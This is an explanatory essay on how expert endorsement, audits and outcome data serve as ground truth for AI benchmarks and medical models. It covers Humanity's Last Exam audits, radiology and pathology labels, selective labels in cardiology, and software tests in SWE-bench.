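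A single expert who is right 85% of the time is 5.7 times as likely to endorse an answer if it is right as if it is wrong, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1. If three experts agree and their errors are independent, the odds multiply to about 182 to 1. With the shared error, their agreement is worth only 7.6 to 1, so the second and third experts add very little to the first. The limit for any number of experts is 9 to 1.

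Errors can also cluster without a common textbook, because some questions are harder than others. If every expert is always right on the easy half of a test and right 70% of the time on the hard half, each averages 85%, and the majority of three is again right on 89%. Adding experts would help in this case, but it would do harm on questions with a wrong answer so tempting that only 40% of experts get them right. A majority of three would be right on 35% of such questions and a majority of nine on 27%. People who write difficult examinations try to come up with tempting wrong answers, and the theorem is least dependable on the questions where they succeed.

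In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a statistical method that does not assume every judge is equally good. Their model gives each question an unknown true answer and each judge a set of error rates, one for every way of mistaking one answer for another. The calculation starts with a provisional answer key, usually the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against it. It then computes a new key, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

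The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, with yes and no equally likely in advance. The first answers yes and the others no. The probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the truth is yes and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is no, so the model gives yes a probability of 89%. The model seems to offer a way out of the regress because it uses only the judges' answers to estimate which judges are reliable.

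The Dawid–Skene model works only if experts' errors are independent given the true answer. If it were applied to the three experts who share an error on 10% of the questions, with yes and no equally common and errors in either direction equally likely, it would estimate each expert's accuracy at 95% and the majority's at over 99%. The true figures are 85% and 89%. The model would still fit their answers perfectly, because three independent experts who were each right 95% of the time would agree and disagree in the same proportions. Statistics on the answers alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

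To use the model, we also have to assume that the judges are better than chance. If we swapped yes and no throughout the key and changed every judge's accuracy from 95% to 5%, the model would fit the votes equally well. We prefer the original key because we already have reason, apart from the votes, to believe that experts usually get things right.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

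*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an examination of 2,500 questions meant to be difficult for the best models of the time. The organisers added a further condition, keeping a question only if the models they tried it on got it wrong. Contributors had to check this when they submitted a question. Reviewers then went over the submissions in two rounds, first rating how well each question fitted its field and how complex it was, then selecting the best ones. After publication, the organisers ran a bug bounty in which outsiders could report errors.

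The instructions called for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer". But reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. By the argument from access, approval without that check is weak evidence that the answer key is correct. The writer may have spent days on the question, while a reviewer with five minutes is in much the same position as the raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task, who had three minutes to judge each of the model's answers.

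This weakness is serious because the organisers keep only questions that models fail. A model can fail a question because it doesn't know the answer or because the key is wrong. If the key is wrong, a model passes only by making the same mistake as the writer, and even a model that gives the true answer fails. The organisers therefore keep nearly all the questions with wrong keys and only some of those with right ones.

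Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong answer keys, and models fail 20% of the sound questions and 95% of those with wrong keys. If the organisers keep only the questions that models fail, the examination will contain 180 sound questions and 95 with wrong keys. About 35% of its questions will then have wrong keys, compared with 10% of the submissions.

As models improve, filtering for questions they fail leaves a larger share with wrong keys. If models fail 80% of the questions with correct keys, about 12% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. If they fail only 5%, the share is 68%, and if they fail none, it is 100%.

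Careful review can offset the effect, but only if it catches most of the wrong keys. In the example where 35% of the keys are wrong, reviewers who caught half of them would bring the share down to 21%. They would have to catch four out of five to get back to roughly the 10% that the contributors started with. A reviewer who stops after five minutes probably won't catch that many on questions designed to be hard for specialists.

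The disagreement items described earlier have a milder form of the same problem, because selecting questions on which any reasonably competent judge, human or machine, disagrees with the answer key will raise the share of questions whose key is wrong.

### The audit of the chemistry and biology questions

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam after finding them puzzling. Its auditors report that 29% of the text-only questions, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that directly conflict with peer-reviewed evidence (quoted in the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025). Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered 321 questions and used FutureHouse's own search agent, Crow, together with independent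 experts. The auditors found support for about half of the answers and classed roughly another 20% as "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depends on interpretation. Because this category is much larger than the 3.7-point margin, the true error rate depends a good deal on how its answers are judged.

The auditors blame the incentive to defeat the models. They think it led contributors to write trick questions that also confused the reviewers and the contributors themselves. Three of their examples show how much the supposed errors differ.

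The first question asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampule punctured in a sterile environment, meaning how long its contents may still be used. The answer key gives one hour, and the question's writer cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. The auditors read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, while an ampule's contents should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. The auditors also found a likely source of the error, a slide from a California pharmacy meeting that can give the impression that the limit covers ampules. AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer, apparently after reading the same slide. If so, a poll of people and programs that had seen the slide would have confirmed the wrong answer.

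In another question, the writer asks which foods adult snakeflies "have been recorded" eating, and the answer key lists nectar. The auditors searched the literature and found nectar-feeding in related insects but not in snakeflies. They admit that a keyword search could miss a record of a single sighting. One genuine record would make the key right, since the question is only whether a record exists. The auditors' failure to find one is some evidence against the key, but not enough to call the answer "widely contradicted".

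The third example is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. The auditors object that people have made only five atoms of it, that chemists predict it would be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. The dispute is partly about words. Someone who counts every element in that column of the periodic table as a noble gas, and every atom on Earth as terrestrial matter, can defend the answer without denying any of these facts. The question is still bad because it was supposed to have a single answer.

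Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the examination as a whole, and with about 18% in a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They say the latter figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, as in a procedure close to FutureHouse's.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many objections it takes to count an answer as doubtful. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers and correctly objects to 60% of wrong ones. If one objection is enough, they flag 14% of the sound answers and 94% of the wrong ones. If it takes two, they flag less than 1% of the sound answers but only 65% of the wrong ones. Either rule can miss wrong answers and flag sound ones, so neither rate is simply the share of answers that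 are wrong. The sets of questions also differ, since the makers' review included health.

Phan and colleagues defend their figure by pointing out that other difficult benchmarks show similar disagreement, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. (Psychiatrists sometimes agree very little, as a later section describes.) This is a fair comparison with other tests, but it does little to defend the answer key. If competent physicians often disagree about a question after considering it properly, the question probably doesn't have the single unambiguous answer that the instructions required, and a model that gives the minority view hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

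### Rechecking the whole examination

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba later conducted a larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026). They judged the problem, the final answer and the written rationale separately for all 2,500 questions.

In the first stage, outside specialists assessed each part of a question, and several leading models each attempted the question eight times. Internal experts weighed this evidence and passed a question only if they had positive reason to think the problem was sound and the answer correct. They passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, as did models, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" set, with a note on why each was uncertain and what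 expertise might resolve it.

The auditors accepted roughly 1,600 of the 2,500 original answers. These included the answers to the 668 questions that passed the first stage and about half of the answers to the remaining questions, which were also fully valid. Some revisions corrected a formula's typesetting or filled a gap in the rationale rather than changing the answer.

Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the questions whose problem or answer they had changed. All seven models whose scores they list improved by 30 to 40 percentage points on these questions, and by about 8 to 12 points on the full set. Four of them show the pattern (the figures are for text-only questions):

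| Model | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, revised version | Full set after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 29.0% |

For most of the models, the gain on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If the other questions stayed the same, the auditors must have changed the problem or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

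The last two columns fit the selection effect fairly well. After the repairs, all seven models did better on the changed questions than on the full set, and Grok did much better. We would expect this if many of these questions were fairly ordinary and got into the examination only because a wrong answer key or garbled wording made the models appear to fail.

Scores may instead have risen because the experts were drawn towards the models' answers, which they could see while repairing the questions. Models also proposed some of the repairs. This influence would raise scores whether or not the new keys were true. Zhai and colleagues say that they used the models' answers only as auxiliary evidence and did not treat agreement among models as proof. This is sensible because models trained on similar text can also share errors, but we can't tell from this rule how much the experts were influenced.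 A better test would have a separate group repair a sample of the questions without seeing any model's answer, and compare the two sets of keys. Until someone does this, the higher scores are weak evidence that the new keys are better, and the reasons given for individual corrections are more informative.

### What overruled the first experts

A sceptic can describe all this as some experts' endorsements replacing others'. Experts wrote the answer keys, other experts rejected some of them, and Alibaba's internal experts decided which repairs to accept. FutureHouse's auditors decided which papers mattered and what counted as a conflict. The main error rate also depends on how many dissenters it takes to count an error. If a third company audited the audits, it would presumably overturn some of the corrections, and the sceptic would see no reason to treat its audit as final either.

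The alternative is that the corrections cited evidence which the first experts were bound to accept, given what they had already said. One of Zhai and colleagues' mathematical cases is a clear example. The question asked for a general formula for the dimension of a certain space (the global sections of a twisted cotangent bundle on *n*-dimensional projective space). The auditors worked out the dimension for small values of *n* and found that the key's formula gave different numbers. The correct formula is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Whoever wrote the key had claimed that it held for every *n*, so a single counterexample refutes it, and it makes no difference whether a professor or a student found it. (Mathematical keys go wrong elsewhere too, and the errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, come up in the section on mathematical proofs.)

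We may be able to tell the two readings apart by asking whether someone with no standing in the field could have gotten the answer corrected. If the only reason to prefer the new answer is that a more senior person gave it, one endorsement has only replaced another. But if a first-year student could have forced the change by pointing to evidence, the correction probably didn't depend on seniority.

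The ampule question passes this test reasonably well. The writer appealed to a particular chapter, so he can't easily dismiss the chapter's rule on ampules. A student could point to the passage, though a dispute about how to read it might still need a pharmacist. The rule itself is a human decision, and the Pharmacopeia's endorsement makes the answer right. Endorsement by the question writer or the auditors doesn't, and they can all be wrong about what the Pharmacopeia decided.

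The snakefly correction does much worse, because accepting it requires trusting that the auditors searched thoroughly, which is mainly a judgement about the auditors. But a student could prove them all wrong with one reliable record of a snakefly drinking nectar. Such a record could not refute an answer that rested only on the auditors' approval.

Another of Zhai and colleagues' corrections depended on how they interpreted the question. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a language model, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than always", because tiny numerical differences between computations on a graphics chip can change the probabilities slightly. The auditors changed it to "always", because the acceptance rule compares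 the probabilities that the two models assign, and for identical models their ratio is exactly 1. That is certain for the algorithm, but the original writer may have been right about real hardware, so the auditors had to decide that the question was about the algorithm.

GPQA provides a little evidence about whether experts accept such corrections. Specialists who simply deferred to the official answer would probably concede nearly every disagreement once they saw it. The specialists in GPQA conceded a clear mistake in some cases, but in many others they did not. This is more consistent with responding to reasons than with following authority, although some may have been unsure of the answer and others too stubborn to admit an error.

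HLE-Verified also gives some evidence against the purely sceptical reading, because its auditors left answers undecided where they lacked a way to check them. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass the first stage, they judged about 60% of the answers valid and 37% invalid, and left few undecided. In engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters undecided. If a label needed only approval, they could have approved or rejected those answers too, instead of leaving more than a quarter of the examination without a certified key. Whom they hired explains only part of the difference between subjects. The repair stage covered only mathematics and certain sciences, but these included physics, where most of the flagged answers also remained undecided.

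The sceptic still has a good reply for biology and chemistry. People write and approve peer-reviewed papers too, and scientists can share an error just as examiners can. The auditors often relied on such papers, and nobody repeated the experiments in them. As with the encyclopaedia behind TruthfulQA's answers, a mistake that has spread through the papers will probably reach the question writer, the auditor and the model. Having more people read those papers would help no more than adding a tenth expert to the nine in the table. Somebody eventually has to check the claim by direct observation, for example by watching what snakeflies eat.

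## Radiology: doctors' readings, biopsies and patients' pain

A radiologist can say that a shadow on a mammogram looks like cancer, and a biopsy or the patient's health over the next few years may then show whether it was. A label based on such a result, rather than on anyone's opinion about the case, is an outcome label. Developers have trained diagnostic software on both radiologists' opinions and outcome labels, so radiology is a good place to compare the two.

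### Five tools at one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019, while it was deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. They sat in on 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews with the managers involved, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

All five tools had impressive published scores, usually the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen case with the disease above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The managers then ran their own pilot studies, for which they needed their own labels.

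| Tool | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour (outlines the tumour on an MRI scan) | Outlines by one of four experts, corrected by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age (estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray) | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Chest triage (moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue) | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
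| Mammogram (marks malignant regions) | Biopsy results within 120 days | One breast radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound (rates how suspicious a lump is) | Biopsy results, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Biopsy or three-month follow-up for some cases, one radiologist for most |

The first three tools were trained on radiologists' opinions, and the two breast tools were trained mainly on outcomes. The pilots relied almost entirely on radiologists' judgments, although Lebovitz and colleagues write in one passage that the mammogram pilot also used biopsies or follow-up where possible. The managers knew that the professional standard for breast cancer is pathology or long-term follow-up, but these are slow and expensive, and published AI studies often rely on a radiologist's judgment too.

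None of the five tools met expectations. In one case the brain tool's outlines included half the scalp, and the bone-age tool often differed from the hospital's own readings. But a pilot can disappoint because the tool is wrong, because the radiologist who wrote the labels is wrong, or because the hospital follows a different convention from the developers. If the only labels are doctors' readings, no one can tell from the results which of these happened.

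When the managers went back to their own labels, they projected one of the neuroradiologist's tumour outlines on a screen, found patchy areas in it and disagreed about how they would have drawn it themselves. Several standards for outlining tumours exist and give different results. Bone age has competing reference atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same hand differently on another day. One manager asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" and answered that they didn't know. The managers had discovered that nobody had a way to find out how good their colleagues were at several of these tasks, not that their colleagues were bad at the job.

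Oddly, the three tools with no outcome data moved forward, while the two breast tools stalled. The managers had fairly sensible reasons. They thought so little of the existing way of measuring brain tumours that even a flawed tool seemed likely to improve on it. The triage tool only changes the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so its mistakes do less harm. With the breast tools, the managers knew what a proper check would be and that they hadn't done it. As one of them pointed out, a missed cancer can take at least a year to show up, and the pilot's follow-up lasted three months.

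### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment using a distinction between know-what and know-how, taken from research on organisations. Know-what is knowledge that people can state and record, such as a diagnosis. Know-how is the practical skill an expert uses to reach it, much of which she can't put into words. In their view, the developers trained and scored the tools on radiologists' know-what and left out the know-how that makes an uncertain diagnosis good enough to act on. Radiologists also rely on know-how to defend their work. If a patient sues over a missed diagnosis, the radiologist's defence is that she followed the profession's practices, whether or not her diagnosis was right.

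Some of what Lebovitz and colleagues call know-how is just additional evidence, such as a patient's earlier images. The radiologists who read mammograms for the developers' study didn't look at earlier images, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the tool. In ordinary practice, radiologists regard skipping them as malpractice. The study's readings probably supplied the human score, which the tool beat by 0.11. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the readers as producing the ground truth, but the developers' labels came from biopsies. If the readings did supply the human score, the tool outperformed radiologists who lacked some of their usual evidence, and the argument from access is enough to discount the result.

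The rest of know-how is skill, and it's harder to say how much authority skill should have. Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts keep the final say where knowledge is very uncertain, and that elsewhere developers use measures closer to experts' practice. This resembles the view of Chisholm's methodist, who accepts whatever passes an approved procedure. But a whole profession can follow a careful procedure and still get the wrong answer, so to show that radiologists who compare earlier images make better diagnoses, somebody has to find out which patients had cancer.

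### Training on pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Another group of US researchers, publishing in 2021, replaced the radiologist's opinion with the patient's. They wanted to explain why Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain comes either from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from a problem in the knee that the radiologist's grade doesn't capture. The usual grade, named after Kellgren and Lawrence, runs from 0 to 4 and dates from work on white British patients in the 1950s.

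The data covered 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They had X-rays at up to five visits over four years, which gave 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit. At the same visits, they answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. Their answers make up a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain.

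The researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for, so expert readings helped guide the training even though pain was the main target. They used 2,877 of the patients for training and tested the network on the other 1,295.

Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers tested how much of this gap a measure of severity explains by estimating how much the gap shrinks when Black patients are compared with other patients who have the same severity on that measure.

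| | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap that remains (from 10.6 points) | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Share of racial gap explained | 9% | 43% |
| Share of income gap explained | 16% | 32% |
| Share of education gap explained | 8% | 30% |
| Variance in pain explained (R²) | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The network could have predicted more pain for Black patients by recognising their race from the X-ray, without finding anything painful. To test this, the researchers added race, income and education to their statistical model of pain. The weight on the network's prediction fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. The prediction also did better than the grade within each racial, income and education group they examined, where recognising the group would not help.

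The researchers also trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it can't have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse datasets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to what a network can learn about knees from diverse data. That is plausible, but this comparison alone can't rule out that some of the difference comes from recognising race.

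The researchers also tested other explanations for the network's advantage. The advantage did not come only from using a finer scale than the radiologists' five grades, because R² was still 0.15 when the researchers sorted the predictions into five groups the same sizes as those grades. These groups matched the radiologists' grades for only 49% of knees. Adjusting for age, sex, body mass index, recruitment site and several other factors lowered the weight on the prediction to 0.77. When the researchers trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, its predictions accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grades.

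The researchers acknowledge that all their data came from one study and that they don't know which features of the knee the network uses. An R² of 0.16 leaves 84% of the variation in pain unexplained. They estimated that using the network's measure instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but they couldn't observe how surgeons decide or whether the extra patients would benefit.

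### What the pain scores can overrule

The result doesn't show that radiologists misread the X-rays, because even if they had graded every knee correctly on the scale they used, the network would still have found more signs related to pain. The mistake was to treat the grade as a summary of everything in the knee that might hurt. Adding more radiologists would not have exposed this mistake, because they would have applied the same scale to the same X-rays. The pain scores could expose it because they came from patients, who were not grading X-rays.

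A patient's pain score is a report, as a radiologist's reading is, but she is reporting on her knee and the radiologist on a picture of it. She also has access to the pain that nobody else has, so she has no reason to defer to a radiologist who tells her that the knee can't hurt because the X-ray looks fine. A sceptic who says that the pain score merely replaces the doctor's endorsement with the patient's overlooks these differences.

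In terms of the question from the *Euthyphro*, a patient's statement that her knee hurts right now comes close to being true because she sincerely makes it. This is less so for her questionnaire score, because she may misremember how often the knee hurt, and two people with the same pain may choose different points on a scale. No third person can compare the two pains. If Black and white patients used the questionnaire differently, some of the 10.6 points would reflect how people answer rather than how much they hurt. But answering habits don't appear on an X-ray, so a network given only the X-ray can pick them up only through features that happen to correlate with them. This is why the checks on race matter so much.

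Later visits provide some independent support. Among patients with equal pain at the first visit, those whose X-rays the network rated one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Radiologists, who weren't asked about pain, also gave these patients slightly worse grades later, by 0.07 of a standard deviation after allowing for the first grade.

Somebody still had to choose pain as the target, and no X-ray could have made that choice. The researchers might have trained the network to predict who later had knee surgery, which is an event and may look like a harder fact than a questionnaire. But surgery happens when a doctor offers it and the patient accepts. In these data, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of other patients of having knee surgery, despite reporting more pain. A network trained on surgery would have learned partly who gets offered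 an operation. For the question these researchers were asking, the report was the better label. (Such decisions about what should count as success come up again with software tests.)

### A biopsy still needs a reader

A biopsy diagnosis still depends on opinion, because a pathologist has to look at the tissue under a microscope and decide what it is. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested how far such decisions agree. They had 115 pathologists from eight US states read 60 slides each, with no time limit, and compared the 6,900 readings with a panel's diagnoses. The three internationally known specialists on the panel had first read all 240 slides separately. They were unanimous on 180 and settled the rest by discussion.

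| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Panel members' own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal growth, not cancer, that raises the risk of it) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (an early form that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All slides | 75.3% | 90.3% |

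The overall figure makes ordinary practice look worse than it is, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. *Variability in Pathologists' Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides* (Elmore, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) adjusted for how common each diagnosis is. With that adjustment, pathologists would disagree on about 8% of slides, as The ASCO Post reports, and agree on 97.1% of the benign slides, which make up most biopsies.

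Agreement also depends on which distinction the label records. If a dataset records only whether a cancer is invasive, the 6,900 readings match the panel 98.4% of the time. If it groups DCIS with invasive cancer as "malignant", they match 89.7% of the time. Benign tissue and cancer lie on a continuum, as Elmore and colleagues say, and pathologists have imposed the boundaries on it. People disagree most near those boundaries. Even the same pathologist can reach a different diagnosis on a second reading. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites findings that pathologists who saw the same material again after six months repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases with atypia.

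A finished dataset shows none of this disagreement. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* used 240 slides that three pathologists had labelled by a similar consensus, with one final diagnosis for each slide. A model trained on such labels is given "atypia" and "invasive cancer" as equally certain diagnoses. Pathologists also disagree about lung tumours. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, a study of lung cancer, three pathologists scoring tumours for a particular protein all agreed on 62% of 199 cases.

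A biopsy is nevertheless a better check on a mammogram than a second radiologist. When a radiologist calls a shadow harmless, she is making a claim about tissue that the pathologist can examine directly. He can make mistakes, but a misleading mammogram is unlikely to cause them, so he and the radiologist are less likely to share an error than two radiologists are. If he finds invasive cancer, the radiologist accepts his finding even if she doesn't think he is the better doctor.

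The panel's authority over the other pathologists is weaker, because everyone saw the same slide. Elmore and colleagues concede they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do. Atypia raises the risk of later cancer, so in principle researchers could follow the women and see whose diagnoses of atypia best predicted who became ill. But doctors act on diagnoses. They often treat women diagnosed with DCIS, for example, and nobody can then observe how the disease would have progressed untreated.

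### Outcomes known only for the patients doctors test

Biopsy results are also limited as labels because they exist only for people whom a doctor sent for a biopsy. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases. The problem also occurs outside medicine. A bank, for instance, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit, hiring, policing and child welfare among the fields where researchers have met the problem.

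Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain, and 100 of them have a blocked artery. Everyone has an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, but only an invasive test can show whether an artery is blocked. Doctors give that test to three-quarters of the patients with abnormal ECGs. They test patients with normal ECGs only when something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood result. They are good at spotting who is ill.

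| ECG | Tested | Blocked, among tested | Not tested | Blocked, among untested | Blocked, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal (200 people) | 150 | 45 (30%) | 50 | 15 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Normal (800 people) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 740 | 10 (1.4%) | 40 (5%) |

An abnormal ECG makes a blockage six times as likely. But among tested patients, 30% of those with abnormal ECGs have blockages, compared with 50% of those with normal ones, so a program trained only on tested patients will rate a normal ECG as the more dangerous sign. Its AUC is 0.59 on new patients whom doctors have also chosen to test, which is better than guessing, but 0.22 on untested patients, which is far worse.

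The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. Among people with normal ECGs, the odds of a blockage are 40 to 760, or 1 to 19. Doctors test 30 of the 40 people with a blockage (75%) and 30 of the 760 without one (about 4%), so a person with a blockage is 19 times as likely to be tested. Multiplying the odds by 19 gives even odds among those tested. The better doctors are at picking out the sick patients with normal ECGs, the more misleading the labels become for a program that is given only the ECG.

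All 210 labels in the example are correct, so an audit would find no errors. But they omit the 25 blockages among the people nobody tested. Counting untested people as healthy would put the two groups back in the right order here, but it would mark a program wrong for detecting any of those 25 blockages.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in real ECGs. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an ECG, while others can occur with a normal one. They trained three models on emergency patients who had had the invasive test. The label was whether doctors then reopened or bypassed an artery. Among tested patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers checked the predictions against major heart problems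 or death within 30 days, and the AUCs ranged from 0.381 to 0.478.

These two sets of figures use different outcomes, so the fall between them is not a clean measurement. As Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, a missed case may never lead to a heart attack, and some heart attacks have other causes. But noise in the outcome should pull the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. Models trained on the forms of the disease that show on an ECG reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, so the outcome was reasonably predictable. A model trained on unstable angina, which may leave no trace on the ECG, scored 0.310. Schubert and colleagues conclude that developers should choose targets that can be detected from the model's input and test the model on the people it will be used for, including those whom doctors wouldn't have tested.

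Doctors' judgement therefore affects outcome labels through the choice of whom to test, even though doctors don't decide whether an artery is blocked. The sceptic is right that these choices shape the dataset, but further examination can show where they were wrong. One imperfect way to check is to follow untested patients for a year, as the ultrasound tool's developers did with women who had no biopsy.

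De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a cheaper remedy, adding data for cases where experts consistently make the same decision. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, their agreement is some evidence that such patients are well. This method uses endorsement as evidence, and doctors can agree and still be wrong. In the example, it would probably label all 740 untested patients with normal ECGs as healthy, including the 10 who were not.

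### When treatment removes the outcome

Doctors could have examined the arteries of untested patients, but after a cardiac arrest the outcome itself may never occur. Many survivors arrive at hospital in a coma, and if doctors expect no recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether she would otherwise have woken up.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. The outcome was unknowable for 1,429 of them (57%), because treatment had been limited or another fatal event, such as organ failure, had come first. The simplest approach is to record all of these patients as not having recovered. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors limit treatment. If doctors then follow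 its predictions, they will withdraw support from similar patients, whose deaths will seem to confirm the model.

Shen and colleagues instead used assessments by clinical experts, three to five of whom reviewed each unknowable case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers trained models on both kinds of label and scored them separately, by accuracy where the outcome was known and by agreement with the experts where it wasn't. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could differ substantially on the others. Bringing their own model closer to the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. Shen and colleagues credit Schoeffer and colleagues (2025) with an earlier version of the finding, that different reasonable ways of labelling the unknowable cases produce models that look equally good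 on the known ones but give different predictions.

Here an expert label stands in for an outcome, and Shen and colleagues are careful to call it a signal of what experts believe, not the truth about the patient. Whether a particular woman would have woken up doesn't seem to depend on what the reviewers think, so these cases don't support the constitution claim. They do give the knowledge claim considerable support. Experts can learn from similar patients who received full treatment, but there will be few of them if doctors nearly always withdraw life support after a certain test result. Reviewers trained in the same hospitals may share the pessimism of the doctors who made the decision. Adding a sixth reviewer wouldn't reveal this, but continuing treatment for longer in future patients with that result could.

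## Software tests as a verifiable outcome

Medical outcomes can be slow to arrive, and some never do. A program's outcome is much easier to get, because anyone with the code can run it and see what happens. Developers can therefore train and test language models on programming without asking raters to judge each answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses a program, rather than a person or a reward model built from people's preferences, to decide whether an answer earns a reward. The model attempts a problem many times. The program runs each attempt against a set of tests (or, in mathematics, compares the final number with a stored one) and typically awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The developers then adjust the model to produce answers like the successful ones more often. Wen and colleagues did something similar in their control, training a model on the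 full APPS tests instead of on imitated raters.

RLVR does not end the regress, because even though nobody has to endorse the code for it to pass, people wrote the tests. Several audits of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of programming ability, show how much the results depend on those tests.

### From a bug report to a verdict

SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a task comes about:

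1. Someone reports a problem with the software on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Developers call the report an issue.
2. A developer writes a fix, or patch, usually with some tests to confirm that it works, and the project adopts both.
3. The benchmark's makers take the code as it was before the fix and give it to a model with the text of the issue. The model doesn't see the tests.
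4. The model writes its own patch, and a program runs two sets of tests on it. One set fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.

The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. To call it correct is to claim both that it passes the tests and that a patch which passes them has fixed the bug.

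Whether a patch passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A patch that printed the wrong output would still fail even if every developer on the project voted that it should pass. People can make mistakes in running the tests, but they can usually find them by running the tests again. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the program reading SWE-bench's test logs sometimes read a line of commentary as the name of a test. After repairing the program, they identified 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passes in one version of the benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an older automated repair experiment in which the patched software helped to run its own tests.

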